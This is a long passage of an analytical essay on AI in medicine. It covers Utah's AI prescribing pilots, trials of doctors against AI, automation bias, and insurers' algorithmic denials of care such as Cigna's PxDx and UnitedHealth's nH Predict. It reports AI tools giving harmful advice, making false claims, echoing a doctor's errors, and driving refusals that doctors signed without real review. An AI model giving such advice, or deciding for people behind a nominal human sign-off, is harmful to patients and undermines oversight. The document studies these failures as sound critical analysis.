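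Nolla Health's app goes further than renewing treatments that a doctor once chose, because it can issue a patient's first prescription. An adult with mild or moderate acne photographs their face from five angles. The app then scores the severity of the acne and selects a cream or other topical treatment from a restricted list. It costs from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

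Human review again decreases over three phases. In the first, two physicians review every prescription before the app submits it. In the second, the app sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacist and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the third, physicians review a sample of at least 10 per cent. For Nolla to advance, the app must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95 per cent of the time. It must also catch every "hard stop", a case where the patient doesn't qualify for the drug and the app should call in a physician immediately.

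These conditions are clearer than Doctronic's. Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall short of Nolla's threshold, although the two companies may count disagreements differently. The rule on hard stops is strict only if enough unsuitable patients use the app. If ten did and the app caught all ten, it could still miss as many as a quarter of such patients in the long run.

Acne is a sensible place to try this. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, calls it "comparatively low risk", and a poor choice of cream is usually easy to undo. Reviewing only a sample is harder to defend for the drugs Doctronic renews. Suppose its system issued 1,000 renewals a month and physicians still wanted more information about 9 per cent of them. Reviewing 5 to 10 per cent of the renewals would find about five to nine of those 90 cases. That would be enough to detect whether the system was getting much worse,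 but it would not help the other 80 or so patients.

The results from the early phases also apply only to the system that the doctors checked. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its approval without the same scrutiny. The state signed a separate agreement for each new pilot, so the risk is greater from changes within a pilot. Doctronic's director-approved plan can change only with the state's written consent, but the plan provides for regular updates and continuous improvement, and a new underlying model could behave quite differently from the one that physicians reviewed. Utah could send any substantially changed system back to phase one, though that would take some of the doctors' time that the pilots are meant to save.

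## Doctors deciding with an AI diagnosis in front of them

In its later phases, Utah's pilot removes the doctor from most individual prescriptions. The tool position would keep the doctor involved permanently, with the AI's answer available but the doctor making the final decision. Its supporters usually assume that this protects patients. Researchers have tested that assumption in several trials, mostly on diagnosis, and the results support only part of it.

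### When a doctor's review helps

The more accurate a machine is, the better its reviewer has to be. To put this exactly, suppose an AI system makes the right diagnosis with probability *a*. A doctor reviews every diagnosis, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones, and spoils a share *w* of the right ones by overruling them. After her review, the probability of a right diagnosis is *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. This is higher than *a* only if

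(1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*

which means that she has to repair more diagnoses than she spoils.

In an invented example, a doctor corrects 40 per cent of the AI's errors (*c* = 0.4) and changes 5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones (*w* = 0.05). If the AI alone is right 80 per cent of the time, her review raises accuracy to 84 per cent, but if the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, her review lowers accuracy to 89.5 per cent. Her review improves accuracy only when the AI's own accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *w*), which is about 89 per cent here.

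In practice, *c* and *w* would change as the AI improved. The remaining errors might be ones that doctors also find hard, and automation bias would make doctors less likely to look for them, so *c* would fall. Doctors who trust the system more also overrule it less, so *w* would fall too. A high agreement rate, like the one in Utah, doesn't measure either number, because a doctor can agree with a wrong answer.

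A hospital might reasonably accept 0.895 instead of 0.90 if the errors its doctors caught were missed heart attacks and the errors they introduced were harmless.

To find out whether giving doctors the final say helps, researchers have to compare doctors who use AI with the AI alone. Many trials compare these doctors only with doctors who don't use AI. These trials can show that AI is a useful tool, but few people on either side deny that.

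### Assisted doctors and AI alone

The best-known trial to make both comparisons is now mainly of historical interest. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half the doctors could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as their usual references. Graders who didn't know who had written each answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

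The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent.

Many of the doctors may never have received GPT-4's good advice. They had to decide what to ask, while the researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone. A doctor who asked a narrow question would not have seen the answer that scored 92 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not measure why GPT-4's advantage disappeared. One hypothesis is poor prompting, and another is that doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

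In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues made sure that doctors saw the AI's full analysis. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they gave 70 doctors the same kind of cases and a customised version of GPT-4. The system analysed each case, set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's opinion first, and 43 wrote their own answer first.

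Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 per cent. Those who saw it second averaged 75 per cent before seeing it and 82 per cent afterwards. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores. Better design therefore closed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues had found. The results did not show that giving doctors the final say improved on the AI's scores, but the AI's average came from only 30 answers, so the study could have missed a small effect in either direction.

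*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which 58 doctors completed the cases after training in how to use AI. AI helped these doctors much more, but AI alone still did better than the doctors using it.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
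| Everett and colleagues (means) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (means) | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above the assisted doctors |

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which combined 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. As the review condition would lead us to expect, combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

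An article in the medical journal *JAMA* argues against having doctors work alongside AI. According to Advisory Board (2026), the article cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in about 16 per cent of 302. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary practice, where most diagnoses are easier. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the article makes an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there.

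According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and also needs human judgement and intuition. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because if a doctor's intuition makes diagnoses less accurate, its value has to lie in something other than accuracy.

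### From written cases to patients

Written cases favour AI because somebody has already questioned the patient, examined her and decided which facts belong in the summary. Goh and colleagues warned against treating their result as a reason to let AI diagnose without doctors.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistance in conditions closer to real work. Nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Each patient was assessed once with AMIE, Google's experimental medical AI, and once without it. The cardiologists could look at the original scans and heart tracings, while AMIE had only written reports of them.

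Specialists who didn't know which assessments had been made with AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1 per cent of those made with it and 24.3 per cent of those made without it. They found important omissions in 17.8 and 37.4 per cent respectively. This is good evidence that AI can help a generalist with a specialist's problem. However, the trial did not compare the assisted cardiologists with AMIE alone, so it can't show how much the cardiologists contributed. They did catch some of AMIE's false claims. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the report, then withdrew the claim when a cardiologist questioned it.

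Even a better diagnosis may not make a measurable difference to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care without being doctors, to work with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other, a difference that was not significant after statistical adjustment. The researchers judged that the AI was safe and that any benefit was probably modest. Treatment failed so rarely in both groups that the AI had little room to improve results within two weeks.

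### When the AI is wrong

The average scores don't show what happens when the AI is wrong, which is when a doctor's final say is supposed to matter most. To study this, researchers give doctors wrong advice on purpose.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to about 20 per cent.

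Doctors trained to be sceptical of AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for those who received the unaltered advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. About 70 per cent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

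The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. But an AI that is badly wrong in half its cases is much worse than the systems in the trials above. The experiment shows that doctors follow wrong advice, but we also need to know how often they get it.

A study of real consultations gives a rough idea of both. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model in 2024. The model gave actively harmful advice in 115 consultations, or 7.8 per cent, and 67 harmful recommendations ended up in the final records. If each of those consultations involved one harmful recommendation, clinicians kept out about 42 per cent of them, close to the 40 per cent in the illustration.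 In 118 other cases, the model's advice led clinicians to remove a risk from their own first notes. The tool therefore seems to have prevented more harm than it caused, even though clinicians failed to keep out most of its harmful advice.

Doctors can do better if they know which AI recommendations to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with errors in three of six cases. The half who also saw the model's usual accuracy and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than the other half.

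The rating averaged the judgements of three other language models. Doctors supervised the AI better because the rating showed them when to worry, but if all the models shared a blind spot, the rating would stay green despite the error. The improvement is real, but the doctors' reliance on other models weakens the claim that the human provides an independent check.

A doctor who disagrees with an AI also takes a risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who thinks a thyroid nodule on ultrasound is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the AI's result could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overruling it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking blame if the AI was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for the AI's safety from its developers to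 doctors. This is the moral crumple zone again, and it also affects accuracy, because some doctors will follow the AI against their own judgement if overruling it is riskier for them.

### Meehl's formulas and the broken leg

Psychologists were debating whether expert judgement improves on calculation long before chatbots existed. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person would do from information such as test scores and past behaviour. Either a clinician weighed the information, or a clerk put it into a formula. In nearly all of the roughly 20 studies then available, the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

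Later research mostly reached the same conclusion. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) analysed 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. The formula was clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the clinician in 6 to 16 per cent, depending on the method of analysis. In the rest, they were about equally good. Formulas therefore usually match or beat clinicians, but this doesn't mean that clinicians are bad at prediction.

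One common explanation is that a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, while people are influenced by tiredness or by the last patient they saw. This consistency doesn't fully carry over to generative AI. Everett and colleagues found that their system could suggest different diagnoses when different doctors entered the same case. A large language model is also harder to inspect than a simple formula.

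Meehl recognised an exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula because it doesn't include the fact that matters most. Something similar happened in the cardiology trial, where AMIE flagged that two measurements of how well a patient's heart was pumping disagreed, and inferred that one must be wrong. The cardiologist checked the patient's chart, which had dates that AMIE lacked, and found that both were right because the patient had received treatment between the two tests.

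But people tend to see broken legs where there are none. A doctor who thinks every patient is exceptional will overrule many of the AI's right answers. A hospital could ask doctors who overrule the AI to name the fact it lacked. That would probably reduce *w*, but it would also discourage doctors from correcting an AI that had all the facts and reasoned badly, and it would add to the burden that Toro-Tobon describes.

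### Who should answer first?

If AI is there to check human judgements, as the tool position holds, it seems natural for the doctor to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. That way she thinks about the case before the AI's answer can influence her, and she has her own reasons to compare with it.

The trial by Everett and colleagues offers little evidence that this improves accuracy. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 3 points higher overall than those who answered first, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test that would most affect a patient, they scored 8.9 points higher, which was significant. The trial was exploratory, though, and could reliably detect only large differences.

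Seeing the AI's advice first might also have helped simply because the AI was usually right. Anything that made doctors follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores, but would hurt them when the AI was wrong. A fair test of having doctors answer first would have to include plenty of wrong advice, and this trial did not deliberately add any.

Answering first has a drawback even when the AI is right, because people are reluctant to give up a view they have already stated. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists generally did better with AI but seemed unwilling to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, correct or not. Automation bias in its purest form occurred only about 7 per cent of the time. In terms of the review condition, committing first may raise both *c*, because the doctor resists the AI's errors, and *w*, because she resists its right answers.

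A doctor can find it hard to know when to overrule an AI. Suppose she is right in 75 of 100 cases, the AI is right in 90, and their errors are independent. The AI alone will be right in 22 or 23 cases, and the doctor alone in 7 or 8. If she commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, she finds out when they disagree. To improve on the AI, she then has to overrule it in enough of the 7 or 8 cases where she alone is right, without overruling it in too many of the others.

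Who answers first also affects the AI's analysis. In the trial, doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Everett and colleagues had told the model to disregard the doctor's input. But in the 58 cases they examined, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis 48 per cent of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had.

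*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how a doctor's reasoning affects the diagnoses AI models list, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. When the models were given an expert's reasoning, which included the right diagnosis, they listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this increase was probably the models copying the expert's answer. When they were given the reasoning of an imagined doctor who had missed the right diagnosis, they listed it 5.4 points less often.

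The drop in accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-4o, an older model, fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Some models also repeated dangerous next steps that the imagined doctor had proposed, including ones that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. When the researchers told three of the models that the doctor was uncertain, those models recovered much of their lost accuracy.

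A doctor who shares her view with the AI can therefore get her own mistake back as a second opinion. In principle, this is easy to prevent. The doctor records her diagnosis where the AI can't see it, the AI analyses the case separately, and the two answers appear together only after both are finished. The AI then provides a real cross-check, which is its role under the tool position. This takes more of the doctor's time, though perhaps not much. In the trial, answering first took about a minute longer per case, and the difference was not statistically significant.

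The case for having doctors answer before seeing the AI's diagnosis is stronger if the aim is accountability. A doctor who has worked through a case herself can explain her decision in her own terms and, if she changed her mind, say why, while one who has only read the AI's analysis may be able to do little more than repeat it.

### Losing the ability to disagree

A doctor reviewing an AI's diagnosis can catch its errors only if she could have made the diagnosis herself, and using AI may weaken that ability. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible bowel growths during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least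 one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

The doctors were experienced, and a drop of that size in a few months is worrying. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients in the later period may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier. The study is a good reason to look for loss of skill elsewhere, but one observational study can't establish how common it is.

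Loss of skill matters a great deal to the tool position, which relies on doctors to notice when the AI is wrong. It would matter less if the AI were always available and always better than the doctor. Suppose the doctor in the first illustration works with an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, and long reliance on it reduces the share of its errors she corrects from 40 to 15 per cent. She still wrongly changes 5 per cent of its right answers. Her review now lowers accuracy from 80 to 79 per cent, although the AI is no better than before. Having doctors answer some cases without help, or before they see the AI's answer, might preserve their skill, and would be worth doing even if it made no difference to those cases.

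### A diagnosis is not a decision

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard were both co-authors on the 2024 trial in which GPT-4 outscored the doctors. In October 2026, they published a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which UVA Research News summarises in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and health records, but they defend a role for doctors in deciding how to care for a patient. They argue that this decision has no single correct answer and means choosing which risks the patient should accept, given her goals and circumstances.

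A standard rule in medical decision-making, set out by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer in 1975, makes the difference clear. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has a disease, *B* the benefit of treating her if she has it, and *H* the harm of treating her if she doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as

*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

Suppose two patients each have a 30 per cent chance of a disease, and the drug for it can leave a permanent tremor in the hands. A retired teacher considers that harm a quarter as large as the drug's benefit, so she should take it if the probability of disease is above 20 per cent. A violinist considers the harm and benefit equal, so he should take it only above 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, she should take the drug and he should not. A more accurate AI would give both of them a better estimate of the probability,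 but it could not work out from a scan how bad a tremor would be for each of them.

Diagnosis and treatment decisions are not completely separate. Software that labels a scan "suspicious" applies a threshold that somebody chose, as the designers of Matthias's imagined lung cancer software did. That choice is a value judgment hidden in the diagnosis. An AI that reports a probability leaves more of the decision open than one that reports a verdict.

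Choosing a treatment involves more than values, because some treatments are wrong, and AI may be good at avoiding them. In 159 simulated consultations, epocrates reports, AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90 per cent of cases and primary care doctors in 37 per cent. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists treatment recommendations and diabetes management among the tasks at which language models reportedly outperform doctors. Mitchell's *Better Together* (2025) describes a trial in which doctors with a chatbot did better on several patient-care tasks than doctors without one, and spent more time on each case.

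Parsons and Rodman point out that guidelines and trials reflect the trial participants, while real patients often have several illnesses or want something other than what the trial measured. They argue that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, and that someone has to answer for doing so. They describe the doctor's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". In their view, a doctor who will have to answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

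That last point is partly a claim about competence, because it assumes that doctors decide better when they have something to lose. This is not always true. The specialist in the thyroid nodule case fears being blamed, and this fear, which the patient may not share, pushes her towards a biopsy that she thinks the patient doesn't need.

Their claim about answerability is stronger, because it would hold even if the AI were perfectly accurate. They add the condition that a clinician truly owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who signs a treatment plan she hasn't thought about would not meet that condition. Even a doctor with time to think might struggle to meet it if relying on AI for diagnosis had eroded her understanding of the disease.

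However, the argument from values supports giving the final say to the patient rather than the doctor. The violinist knows what his hands are worth to him. A doctor can help him work that out, and may notice that he has misunderstood the risk or is agreeing to please his wife. An AI could also ask him what he wants, and might have more time to listen. When a patient is unconscious, somebody has to judge what he would have wanted, and some researchers propose using AI for this. For a patient who can speak for himself, Parsons and Rodman give good reasons to have a doctor who explains the options and takes responsibility for the advice, but they need a further reason why an AI could not advise him directly if he chose that.

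## Health insurers' refusals of care

A health insurer can refuse to pay for a treatment that a patient and her doctor have agreed on. Insurance plans in the United States generally cover only "medically necessary" care, and the insurer judges whether a treatment qualifies. This process, which insurers call utilization review, can happen before treatment (prior authorization), during it, or after the bill arrives.

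Traditionally, a nurse screens the request and a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, decides whether to refuse it. Software can be used at any of these points, to check the codes on a bill, estimate how long a patient will need care, or propose a refusal for the doctor to sign. The two best-known disputes involve predictive or rule-based software, not generative AI, but they raise the same question of whether the doctor who signed a refusal actually made the decision.

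### Cigna's refusals in bulk

In 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's insurance plan, sent him a letter signed by one of its medical directors, refusing to pay for the test. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in March 2023 that the same medical director had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

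She was using a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each, and software flagged claims that didn't match. Former employees said doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former employee said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Internal documents showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total.

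PxDx also made it profitable to refuse small claims. Former executives said that refusing a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without review. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, probably less than an ordinary review would have cost. Requiring a doctor's review had therefore protected patients partly by making small refusals unprofitable, regardless of the reviews' quality.

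Cigna disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that the system speeds up payment by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that because the review comes after treatment, it does not deny anyone care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case, Cigna says that its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a refusal. It also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate.

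Some refusals may take a doctor very little time to review, such as when good evidence shows that a test is useless for the patient's condition. But a doctor who reviews a case this quickly could wrongly refuse a patient whose reasons for having the test don't appear in a code.

Van Terheyden's experience also shows that a doctor can review a patient's file and still wrongly refuse a claim. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

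### What the court has decided about Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 in a proposed class action, which would let a few named plaintiffs represent everyone affected. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, a judge mostly assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and considers whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

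According to the plaintiffs, Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used PxDx. Drozd rejected this reading of the promise, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the plaintiffs alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

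He did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way. He did settle one factual question in Cigna's favour, finding on the evidence then available that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named.

Drozd also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits, because none had identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the money. But he let some of the claims about how Cigna made its decisions go ahead. A patient may therefore have a legal complaint because no doctor really made the decision, even if a doctor would also have refused. This complaint resembles the argument that respect for people requires a human decision, but it rests on a promise in the plan and on a California statute.

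The case is much smaller than it was. Another plaintiff left in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two, only one of whom still has a claim under California law. Later that month, the parties asked the judge to approve a new timetable under which the plaintiffs would apply for class-action status by 29 October (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). The judge had earlier set the trial for November 2027. Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law, and no court had ruled on this as of the August filings.

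### UnitedHealth's forecast

The other dispute is about ongoing care. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run version of the federal insurance programme for older people. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. They sued in November 2023, blaming the cutoff on an algorithm called nH Predict.

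*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, explains that nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool helps with recovery planning and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

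Both descriptions of nH Predict could be accurate, because a forecast can help staff plan care and also determine when it ends if they have to follow it. According to the newsletter, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's forecast, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a stay forecast at 20 days could vary by less than five hours. An average across many patients would allow more exceptions, but staff would have to offset stays longer than forecast with shorter ones.

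The plaintiffs' allegation that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate, which many reports have repeated, is based on the share of refusals that were reversed when patients appealed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which is alarming, but nobody would have checked the other 99,800 refusals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90 per cent.

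The court held that federal law displaced several of the state-law claims, but it let claims that UnitedHealth had broken the terms of its plans proceed (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on plan materials saying that clinicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to January 2017. The documents should show, among other things, whether the company designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgement, but the order doesn't decide whether UnitedHealth broke any promise.

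The plaintiffs also want compensation for their premiums. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that customers overpaid for insurance because they didn't get the review they had been promised. UnitedHealth wanted to add the "filed-rate" defence, which can block lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The magistrate judge allowed this on 1 September 2026 and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

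### California's SB 1120

California already required a licensed professional to make any refusal of care on grounds of medical necessity. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, applies this principle to insurers' software by barring any AI, algorithm or other tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on those grounds. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

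AI may still sort requests, summarise records, compare a request with clinical criteria and recommend an answer. It must take account of the individual patient and may not rely solely on group data, which would rule out an unadjusted forecast from past patients. It must not discriminate, and regulators must be able to inspect it. The case for the law applied even to accurate AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024) grants that AI can reach an accuracy that "vastly exceeds human capabilities", but warns that it can reinforce and hide human bias.

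The ban on software decisions does not mention approvals. However, the law also reserves every "determination" of medical necessity for a professional, which could be read to include approvals. This may be one reason the law firm Reed Smith (2024) calls the law "both prescriptive and vague".

Two state regulators enforce the law, one for health care service plans and one for other health insurers. Violations can lead to civil and criminal penalties, and a wilful violation by a health care service plan is a crime. Patients may also be able to enforce the law indirectly through California's unfair competition law, which the Cigna plaintiffs used to sue over the older rule on refusals. But state insurance laws generally don't bind employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and federal law displaces most of them for Medicare Advantage plans like Lokken's.

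The law also limits what customers can choose. Drozd observed that under the older rule, Californians could no longer accept a lower premium in return for letting anyone or anything other than a licensed professional decide medical necessity. Insurers therefore can't delegate refusals to a machine, even for a customer who would prefer a cheap plan that uses an accurate one.

### Other states and Medicare

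Several states passed similar laws in 2025, some of which took effect in 2026. Their wording affects whether an insurer could still use a system like PxDx. Nebraska bars an algorithm from being the sole basis for a refusal, so an insurer could argue that a doctor's signature is enough to comply. Texas bars automated systems from making a refusal even in part, which makes that argument harder. Arizona, whose law took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement, which should rule out signing refusals in batches. Maryland's law closely follows California's.

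Federal rules for Medicare Advantage are looser. According to Reed Smith's summary, Medicare guidance from February 2024 allowed insurers to use AI in coverage decisions as long as human professionals were involved in judging medical necessity.

Medicare began using AI for prior authorisation in January 2026, in a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The trial covers traditional, government-run Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Software can help approve requests quickly, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one.

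Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work, so the clinicians who review their refusals work for businesses that earn more when they refuse more requests. Cigna's medical directors were in a similar position. Requiring a human decision therefore doesn't by itself give the patient an impartial one.

### Why let a machine approve but not refuse?

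California's ban and WISeR treat refusals differently from approvals. The usual justification is that a wrong refusal can leave a patient without care or with a bill she can't pay, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money.

Automatic approvals and refusals also differ in who ends up deciding on treatment, regardless of which does more harm. By the time a request reaches the insurer, a doctor has usually recommended the treatment and the patient has accepted it. A machine that approves payment leaves their decision in place and has the final say only over the payment, while one that refuses may in practice overrule them both.

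Unnecessary treatment can also harm patients. In a 2002 trial, Moseley and colleagues found that keyhole surgery relieved pain from arthritic knees no better than a sham operation, and the surgery carries risks such as infection and blood clots. The surgeon who recommends the operation may also earn money from it. If a machine wrongly approves such an operation, the patient may suffer more than the insurer.

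This objection is convincing for risky treatments with weak evidence. It supports having a person check some approvals as well as refusals before treatment, but not letting machines refuse these treatments. Needless surgery is much more dangerous than a needless blood test, so the level of human review should depend on the treatment as well as on whether the machine approves or refuses it.

A decision can also approve part of a request and refuse the rest. If a doctor requests 30 days of rehabilitation and software approves 19, it has refused 11. California's ban on modifying care covers such decisions, but a rule against only outright refusals would not.

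Software that can approve requests but not refuse them still influences refusals, because it determines which requests a doctor sees. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are unjustified, and the software approves 800 and passes on 200, including 90 of the unjustified ones. Of the requests the doctor sees, 45 per cent are now unjustified, instead of 10 per cent. She has good reason to be more suspicious, but she may start to treat the software's failure to approve a request as a reason to refuse it.

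### Did a doctor examine the case?

Under the laws that require a doctor to decide, regulators still have to work out whether she did. The time spent on each case can expose the worst rubber-stamping. ProPublica reported that one Cigna medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Even at one minute each, those reviews would have taken about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. But meeting a minimum time would prove little, since a doctor can leave a file open without reading it.

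The override rate, or how often doctors reject the software's proposed refusals, is more informative. A rate near zero over tens of thousands of claims suggests that doctors aren't checking the refusals properly, but it could also mean that the software is very accurate. To find out which, an insurer could plant refusals that independent doctors have already judged to be wrong, much as Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals at AI companies. Insurers handle enough claims for this test to work well. If doctors caught 120 of 200 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 53 and 67 per cent.

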